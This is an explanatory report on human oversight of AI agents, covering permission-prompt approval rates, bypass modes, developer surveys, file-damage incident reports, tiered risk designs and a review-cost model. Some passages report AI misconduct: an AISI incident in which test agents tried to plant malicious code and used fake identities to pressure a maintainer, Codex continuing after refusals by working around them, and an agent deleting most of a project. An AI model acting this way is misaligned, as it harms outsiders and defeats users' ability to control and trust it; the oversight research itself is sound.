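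*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for deploying agents that operate computers, combines the approaches in a similar way. The user previews the plan before consequential work begins, confirms individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope, and can interrupt the agent at any time. This would require far fewer decisions from the user than approving every action. Among the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. The number of actions worth confirming is probably higher, because a search for such commands would miss an email to the wrong person or private data in an ordinary upload.

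## Usage logs, surveys and incident reports

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and errors. Usage logs cover people's own projects, where they can lose real work by approving carelessly, but nobody has marked which of the logged requests were dangerous. Surveys and interviews can show why people approve or refuse, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### What a 97% approval rate means

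In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. For example, if 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, while someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%.

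The share of requests that people refuse combines catches with false alarms:

share refused = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If the base rate is 1% and people refuse 3% of requests, they refuse 30 in every 1,000. Very different reviewers fit that description:

| Catch rate | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 |
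| 50% | 5 | 25 |
| 13.6%, as among Anthropic's paid testers | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 30 |

The 97% approval rate would be more informative if dangerous requests were common. Users who refuse 3 requests in 100 can stop at most 3 dangerous ones, so if 10 of those 100 were dangerous, they would catch at most 30% of them. If the share were 20%, which *Options, Not Clicks* found using a broad definition of overreach, the limit would be 15%, though many of those actions may never have produced a prompt. To calculate a catch rate from the logs, someone would have to label a sample of the requests independently and check which ones users had refused.

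Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often, 39% of the time, so they do not agree to everything out of fatigue or trust. Anthropic interprets the gap as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to change it, and a user may do so over a matter of taste. The 39% is therefore better evidence that plan approval helps to confirm what the user wants than that it prevents harm.

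*Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The rate may have risen to 97% because users became less careful, because agents made fewer bad requests, or because the mix of users changed.

### Users who turn the prompts off

The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule can be narrow, allowing only `npm test`, for example. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so an agent allowed to run Python can also use it to delete files. If both figures are shares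 of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone with a rule has given up control over shell commands.

Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes users who made a single sensible click. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative because in those sessions the user decided to do without prompts before seeing any requests.

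The bypass figure is stronger evidence against routine prompts than the approval rate, because it doesn't require guessing whether anyone read the prompts. Suppose people caught half of all dangerous requests when prompts were on. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and were equally dangerous, people would catch only 37.5% overall. A design that asks less often could catch more because people leave it on.

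Turning off prompts may be reasonable when an agent runs on a disposable machine with no valuable data. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in such an environment. It says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

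Bypassing also distorts the approval rate. The people most irritated by prompts may no longer see them, so the logs would cover only those who tolerate prompts or haven't yet found the settings. All these figures also come from an Anthropic article about its own product. The article argues for replacing prompts with auto mode and reports less serious unintended harm in auto mode than under manual approval. Anthropic had good access to the data but also a reason to select figures that made prompts look bad.

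### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

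Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, since new users who approve each action before it runs rarely need to interrupt. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention as they gain experience, but it doesn't show how well they monitor, because the study didn't count the harmful actions they failed to interrupt.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that preventing harm is a small part of it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions into groups, and the most common reasons were:

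| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern what the user wanted or how efficiently the agent was working.

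Short turns are easy to monitor, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. Following a 45-minute turn is more like the sustained watching in Mackworth's clock test than like answering a prompt.

The comparison between new and experienced users doesn't prove that experience changes how people behave. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default setting at the time, so some users may only have been changing it to suit them. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

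Besides Claude Code usage, the study examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One would expect this if approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

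These percentages are rough. Claude made the classifications and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. However, Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the agent's work later. Involvement also doesn't necessarily mean approval, because a person may only have given the instructions.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping in this way can clarify what the user wants without asking the user to approve every command. But an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task will not ask.

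### What developers say about their own reviewing

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The statement was about finished code, so replacing approval prompts with a full review of the results may not scale either. Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, used by 63%. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

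The survey also asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

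Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions are different skills. A code reviewer can return to a change that already exists, while someone answering a prompt has to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet. Consistent with this, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. A preview of what an action would change might help other reviewers in the same way, though the survey can't show that inspecting comparisons made developers more careful.

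Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. Learning about an incident probably doesn't make people careless. Those who know more may feel better able to tell which requests are safe, or may rely on watching the agent instead. Either way, warnings alone seem unlikely to make developers review actions more closely.

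Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) said they stepped in over a risky or destructive command. This agrees with the reasons in Anthropic's logs. Misunderstandings probably come up far more often than risky commands, so the lower figure isn't evidence that people are bad at stopping risky commands.

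The sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, mostly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in agents. The team discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously quickly, and probably lost some honest answers. The 64% measures a habit rather than a rate of mistakes, since, as the team points out, approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable.

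*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

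People probably overstate their care in such surveys. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and more should have done so if nearly half had read each prompt carefully. The comparison is loose because the testers were not the people surveyed, but it is a reason to trust respondents who admit to carelessness more than those who say they are careful.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they are more careful when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works when the danger is visible. In the invoice example, the request to send report.csv would look expected and harmless.

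The same problem affects users' firm boundaries. In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But a script can read a password file without the prompt mentioning it, so a user may allow such access without realising. This may be why people ask for records of what an agent has done. In the same survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, whereas 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents kept or checked logs of agents' actions.

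*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns software makers not to treat repeated approvals as proof of a preference. Someone who approves the same request ten times in a row may want a standing rule, or may be tired and short of time. A system that learns from those approvals could permanently allow actions the person approved only out of fatigue.

Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that Codex had worked around the refusals and could not tell whether its new approach complied with them. A refusal may mean "not this command" or "don't try to do this at all", and most prompts don't let the user say which.

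### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers, who talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. The developers relied on four shortcuts: assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimming for anything odd, and trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

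Dhanorkar and Passi see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, not laziness. They are probably right about throwaway prototypes. For anything else, relying on the plan or the tests is risky, because agents often depart from their plans and faulty code can pass basic tests.

A developer who combines several shortcuts may gain less than it seems, because the evidence often comes from one source. If the agent wrote the plan, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can appear in all three, and they will still be consistent with each other. One interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Comparing two agents is a better check, provided they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

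Developers still reviewed some work in full. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing how it worked. This review was a way to take responsibility for the code as well as to prevent harm. It was also time-consuming, since developers said they had to go over the code again each time the agent revised it.

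Few of the 17 people Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed monitored their agents while the agents worked. This seems to contradict Anthropic's account of experienced users, and it differs from Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The dates may explain part of these differences. Dhanorkar and Passi held their interviews in July and August 2025, and their participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the same company as the researchers. The later survey is larger, but people who say they watch an agent's output may mean anything from reading each step to glancing at the screen now and then.

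### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 public reports, most of them from GitHub, of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had done damage. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290, mistakes by the model to 168, and failures of the harness to 218. Many reports had more than one cause.

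In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both problems). Clearer wording might have helped in those 31. In the 80, users had no prompt to read, so clearer wording would have helped only if it had persuaded them to leave the prompts on.

One of the uninformative prompts came from Codex. The user asked it to replace a word in a file, and it requested permission to run a shell script that most people would struggle to read. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who accepted that offer just to change one word would also let Codex edit other files later without asking.

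Overly strict safeguards can have the same result. In another report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection entirely because it had blocked the agent from clearing out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of these mistakes, 40% of those with information on whether the user could recover involved permanent loss, either total or partial. Most users noticed the harm immediately, so reviewing the agent's work afterwards would often have revealed the damage without repairing it.

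Nobody can calculate the risk of turning off approval from these reports without knowing how many sessions with and without approval went well. The 80 reports in which approval was off make up 28% of the total. About 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so if the two figures were comparable, sessions without approval would be only slightly overrepresented among the reports. But the figures are not really comparable, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. Sessions without approval may also be longer, or more likely to run where little can go wrong.

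Public reports also miss many cases. A user who refuses a dangerous deletion has no incident to report, and someone whose password leaked silently doesn't know about the leak. Others may not mention that they approved the command themselves, in which case 105 is too low. The collection is therefore useful for learning how approval fails, but not for estimating how often. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and used an AI agent to label the full set, then reviewed the agent's output.

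### A malicious contribution that a maintainer refused

Human review sometimes works even when an agent is trying to defeat it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

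The maintainer was in a much better position than someone answering an approval prompt. Checking contributions from strangers is a normal part of a maintainer's job, and a maintainer doesn't need the agent to finish its task. The code also couldn't affect the project until someone accepted it, so there was time to review it. The case is good evidence for having an independent person review work before it takes effect, but weak evidence for asking users to approve each action. No person approved the agent's steps as it took them, and AISI learned of them only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic.

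AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers catch such code, and if another maintainer had accepted similar code, it might still be undiscovered.

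## Sending only the risky actions to a person

Only 0.3% of the coding actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data matched a pattern for irreversible commands. If software could reliably identify these and other equally serious actions, a person could review only those and let the rest run. A tiered design sorts every action into a risk tier, and all actions in a tier get the same treatment. The sorting is the weak point, because a harmful action placed in the wrong tier can run before anyone sees it.

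### Four tiers and five actions

A system can sort actions into tiers by how easy they are to undo, how much harm they could do, whether they affect outsiders, and how uncertain their effects are. Huang and Zhou use the first two criteria. Yan also records whether an action affects other people, money or the physical world, and whether it involves sensitive data such as health records. Uncertainty matters because a script the system can't interpret could belong in any tier.

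| Tier | What the system does | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Carries out the action and logs it | Easy to undo and affects only the user's own files |
| Announce | Carries out the action and tells the user, sometimes after a short delay | Possible to undo, but the user may want to know |
| Ask | Waits for a person to decide | Hard to undo, costly, or uncertain in its effects |
| Forbid | Blocks the action without asking | So harmful that no single approval should allow it |

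In Huang and Zhou's design, the system checks for forbidden actions first, so that no other rule can let them through. It then runs any action on an approved list and sends everything else, including actions nobody foresaw, to a person. This design has no tier for actions that run with a notice, but the coding agent in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) has one. Actions that the agent scores as safe run silently and appear only in a summary at the end of the session. Riskier actions run with a one-line notice, and only the riskiest wait for the developer's approval.

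Suppose an agent is updating the catalogue of an online shop and proposes five actions:

1. It corrects a spelling mistake in an unpublished product description. The shop keeps old versions, so the action runs.
2. It moves 40 outdated photos to a bin that empties after 30 days. The owner could still want some of them, so the system moves them and announces it.
3. It invites a photographer to a meeting on Monday. The agent could withdraw the invitation later, but an outsider might already have read it. The system announces the invitation and waits 60 seconds before sending it, so that the owner can cancel.
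4. It permanently deletes an old customer database. The system asks the owner.
5. It sends customers' card details to an unknown address. The system forbids this.

The system would rate an action as riskier if its effects were uncertain. If the agent tried to correct the spelling mistake by running a script whose other effects were unclear, the system would ask a person for approval.

Yan suggests countdowns like the one in the third action for steps that the user can reverse. A user who agrees doesn't have to do anything, and the agent never waits long. But the system treats silence as consent, so the countdown protects only someone who is watching. If the agent worked overnight, the invitation would go out after 60 seconds whether or not the owner had seen the notice.

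For actions in the ask tier, an agent needs a way to reach an approver who is not at the screen. South describes an existing standard for sending the request to a trusted device, such as the approver's phone. In one of South's examples, an agent spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. If the signing bonus exceeds company policy, the agent asks the right manager to approve it and carries on with the rest.

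### Lowering an action's tier

The right tier depends on both what the agent does and where it works. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, so a deletion inside one can destroy only what the sandbox contains. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of containment, from a sandbox around one process to a cap on the agent's whole budget. They point out that OpenAI's Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

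A spending limit does the same for money. The marketing analyst in South's example could not approve hundreds of calls to an advertising system, but could set a daily budget and a list of permitted targets in advance. South wants the advertising system to enforce these limits, so that they hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. With a cap of €500 a day, the agent can change thousands of bids without spending more than that. South also suggests credentials that stop working after a set number of uses, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before a time limit runs out.

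In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, users set limits on shopping in advance by signing an instruction that states the conditions for a purchase. If the user has authorised the agent to buy without asking again, it can buy an item that exactly meets those conditions. Otherwise the user signs for the specific purchase. Both routes leave a signed record of who authorised the payment, so this design can keep clear who is responsible while asking the user less often.

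Backups lower an action's tier by making the loss smaller. Deleting a database may set people back by only half an hour if there is a copy that the agent can't delete too. But backups can't undo the leak of a password, so disclosures should stay in a high tier.

These limits also get in the way of useful work. A coding agent with no network access can't download a library it needs, and a €500 cap stops a legitimate purchase of €600. It often makes sense to put actions beyond such a limit in the ask tier instead of blocking them, so that a person decides whether to allow the €600 purchase.

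### When a review is worth its cost

If an action runs without review, the expected loss is the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the loss it would cause. A reviewer prevents only the share of harm that they catch, and the review has costs of its own. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss, and *c* the reviewer's chance of catching a harmful action. Let *r* be the cost of the review, including the agent's waiting time and any safe actions refused by mistake, and *a* the cost of the attention it takes from other reviews. Then:

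expected cost without review = *p* × *L*

expected cost with review = (1 − *c*) × *p* × *L* + *r* + *a*

Asking a person is worthwhile when it lowers the expected cost, which is when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *a*

This is the earlier condition for checking an irreversible action, with the cost of attention added. That cost depends on what else the reviewer has to judge:

*a* = fall in the catch rate caused by one more request × total expected loss from the other requests

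Suppose the reviewer's time is worth €60 an hour and a review takes 30 seconds. If *r* includes only that time, it is €0.50. The reviewer has 40 other requests that day, each with a 1% chance of causing €5,000 of damage, or an expected loss of €50. If one more request lowers the catch rate for those 40 by 0.1 percentage points, *a* is 0.001 × 40 × €50 = €2. The lost attention costs four times as much as the time, and a review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than €2.50 of expected harm.

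The tenth of a point is an assumption. The decline among Anthropic's testers works out at roughly a quarter of a point per prompt. With a reviewer who catches half of all harmful actions, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected harm prevented by a review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved versions | 2% | €10 | €0.10 | Run |
| Permanently delete a customer database | 1% | €20,000 | €100 | Ask |
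| Delete the same database when there is a backup | 1% | €30 | €0.15 | Run |
| Email a customer | 1% | €500 | €2.50 | Borderline |

The edit is more likely to be wrong than the deletion, but the owner can fix it in ten minutes. The deletion is worth reviewing even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, because a review would still prevent €27.20 of expected harm. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for actions at either extreme. The borderline email needs a more careful estimate, because halving its chance of harm would make it clearly not worth reviewing.

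The rule also shows why unnecessary prompts do harm. If the system sent the reviewer 100 routine edits on top of the other 40 requests, reviewing the edits would prevent about €10 of expected harm but take €50 of the reviewer's time. It would also lower the catch rate for the other 40 requests by ten percentage points, adding €200 of expected loss. Turan's model of a reviewer who tires led to the same conclusion.

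When the reviewer can't see the danger, as in the invoice example, *c* is close to zero and a prompt is nearly useless, however large the possible loss. The system has to show the reviewer more, contain the action or forbid it. Forbidding an action makes sense when the harm likely to get past the reviewer outweighs the action's benefit. If a request to send out card details had a 50% chance of being malicious and a malicious one could cost €100,000, a reviewer who caught half of the malicious requests would still leave an expected loss of €25,000 per request.

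The rule covers only the prevention of harm. A safe action may still need a person's approval to settle intent or responsibility.

### Yan's comparison of three designs

In August 2026, Yan compared per-action approval with two designs that ask less often. Yan preregistered the experiment, recording the analysis plan before the main data collection began. The 34 people described earlier made up the per-action approval group, one of three groups. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent dealt with email, arranged a ride to the airport and prepared a trip. In seven of its 18 actions, the agent overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

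For the automated screening group, a language model had decided in advance to allow eight actions and send the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Participants in the standing rules group chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

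| | Per-action approval | Automated screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions and setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help people catch more overreach. The screening model removed only harmless actions, so overreach rose from 39% to 70% of the prompts. Yan also told these participants that the agent would ask when it was unsure. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. But overreach was common in both groups, and people spent only about two minutes making decisions, probably too short a time for fatigue to matter, so the result doesn't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who would otherwise answer hundreds.

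The standing rules did worse mainly because they settled so little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The overreach then divided as follows:

| What happened to the overreach | Actions (of 245) |
|---|---|
| Ran automatically under an "allow" rule | 15 |
| Blocked automatically by a "never" rule | 31 |
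| Sent to the participant, who approved it | 133 |
| Sent to the participant, who denied it | 66 |

Participants who had set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, well above the rate in the other groups. Part of the gap is a selection effect. Someone who had chosen "never" for private data, for instance, received no prompt about reading private messages, so the people most likely to refuse were not asked. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Of the 31 people in this group who saw a prompt to add travel insurance, 19 approved it. Even if the four who saw no prompt had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% under per-action approval. Yan's data can't show why, but people who had just written rules may have assumed that anything they were still asked about was within bounds.

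"Ask" was a reasonable choice for categories that mixed wanted and unwanted actions, since a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride. For private information, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything participants wanted, but they couldn't know that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". When an "ask" rule sent participants an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, they approved it 24 times out of 56. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise and suggests showing people which future decisions the rule will send back to them. The software could also offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient after repeated approvals.

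After adjustment for differences between actions, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than screening (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups still reported a high level of control.

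Assignment to groups was not fully random, because after the randomised recruitment Yan added people to the standing rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25 points, so the later recruits did not create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had set standing rules. As in the other experiments, participants had nothing of their own at risk. The screening group also had an unusually good filter, a model that missed none of the seven overreach actions. A real filter would miss some, and no reviewer could catch those.

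### Mammograms that get one reader or two

Breast cancer screening has tested directing human attention by risk on a much larger scale. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, although Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with an AI program that scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

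*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

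| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a trial comparing AI-supported screening with double reading, radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 recalls of women without cancer, compared with 765). This is strong evidence that a reviewing system can cut human work nearly in half without missing more. AI-supported screening also met the trial's main criterion, which was to leave at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading.

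The evidence that AI-supported screening missed fewer cancers is weaker. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% may therefore overstate the improvement. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas.

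In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Low-risk mammograms got one reading instead of two, whereas an agent's low-risk actions usually get no human review. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving risky cases extra scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the other cases can go unreviewed. Halving the number of reviews would also do little to help a person who faces 600 requests an hour.

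### Driverless taxis that ask for help

One person can support many driverless taxis, because the taxis make most decisions without human involvement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one hour of an assistant's time for every 34 rides. Each assistant covers about 43 vehicles, whereas four agents fully occupied a reviewer in the earlier example.

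A vehicle contacts the assistants when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need a new path around. They do not watch the vehicles continuously. Waymo (2024) compares the request to phoning a friend and says the vehicle keeps making decisions while it waits. Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey adds that the vehicle can reject the advice, that answers take seconds on average, and that the vehicle resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. If it loses the connection, it finds a safe place to pull over. Aurora's driverless trucks have a similar fallback. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody answers a request, the truck should remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

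This avoids much of the queueing problem, because a late answer rarely leaves the vehicle stuck or in danger. The agents in Wang and colleagues' model get a similar benefit by doing other work while they wait.

It is hard to judge from outside how well the arrangement works. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies including Waymo and Aurora, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Without that figure, the ratio of 43 vehicles to one assistant doesn't show how busy the assistants are or how selectively the vehicles request help. The companies were also defending their practices to a critical senator.

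Even when a system refers the right decision to a person, that person can get it wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assistant replied "No", and the vehicle passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Senator Ed Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Better sorting would not have prevented the mistake, because the vehicle had already referred the question to a person.

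### Why an agent's actions are harder to score

A program that scores mammograms does the same task on the same kind of image every time. Doctors also eventually learn many of the right answers, because a missed cancer often causes symptoms, so researchers can check the scores against outcomes. A driverless taxi faces more varied situations, but most of the information it needs is visible around it, and it can usually slow down or stop when its software is uncertain.

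An agent's actions have no such common form, and the same command, such as `git push`, can carry very different risks in different situations. If an agent sends a private file to the wrong person, the developers may never find out. If they don't, they will count the action as safe and learn the wrong lesson from it. Attackers can also disguise a harmful request as a routine one, whereas tumours and school buses aren't deliberately disguised.

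Agents can often try an action on a copy first or save the old version, whereas a clinic can't undo a missed cancer. Limiting the harm an action can do may therefore be more reliable than trying to predict which actions will go wrong.

### Wrong tiers, harmless steps and drift

Yan's work also suggests how often software would choose the wrong tier. Yan built a program in which a language model reads each tool's name and description and assigns the tool to categories such as spending or deleting, then tested it on tools that people had already labelled, including deliberately difficult ones. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the program was confident about most of its mistakes.

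Sorting errors limit what even a good reviewer can achieve:

share of harm caught = share of harmful actions sent to the reviewer × share of those the reviewer catches

If the system sends 86% of harmful actions to a reviewer who catches 60% of them, it stops 52% overall. To match someone who sees every action and catches 60% of the harmful ones, the reviewer would have to catch 70% of the harmful actions they receive. That may be realistic if fewer prompts make people more attentive over a long day, but Yan's short experiment found no such improvement. The 14% that the system misses is a share of tools, not of actions, so the share of harmful actions it misses could be larger or smaller. The program also treats an email to a colleague and an email to a journalist alike, because it looks at what a tool can do in general.

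A system that sorts actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. If purchases under €20 run without approval, an agent can buy 50 items at €19 each and spend €950 without a prompt. Huang and Zhou recommend containment partly because actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". A daily budget would stop the purchases, but a similar limit is harder to set for private information, because one leaked file may be enough to cause harm. A system could instead move all outgoing messages to the ask tier once the agent has read restricted data. That would have sent the invoice request to a person, but for the rest of the session it would also ask someone to approve harmless messages.

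Tiers can also drift towards allowing more actions without approval, because people notice every prompt but not the harm it prevents. *Hedwig* builds in some of this drift by having the agent learn from a developer's decisions. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make the agent less likely to ask about that file again, and three refusals make it more likely. Shukla and colleagues include some protection against excessive trust. Fixed prohibitions don't weaken with experience, developers can revoke individual permissions, and some actions, such as reading a file for the first time, are still checked even when the developer trusts the agent.

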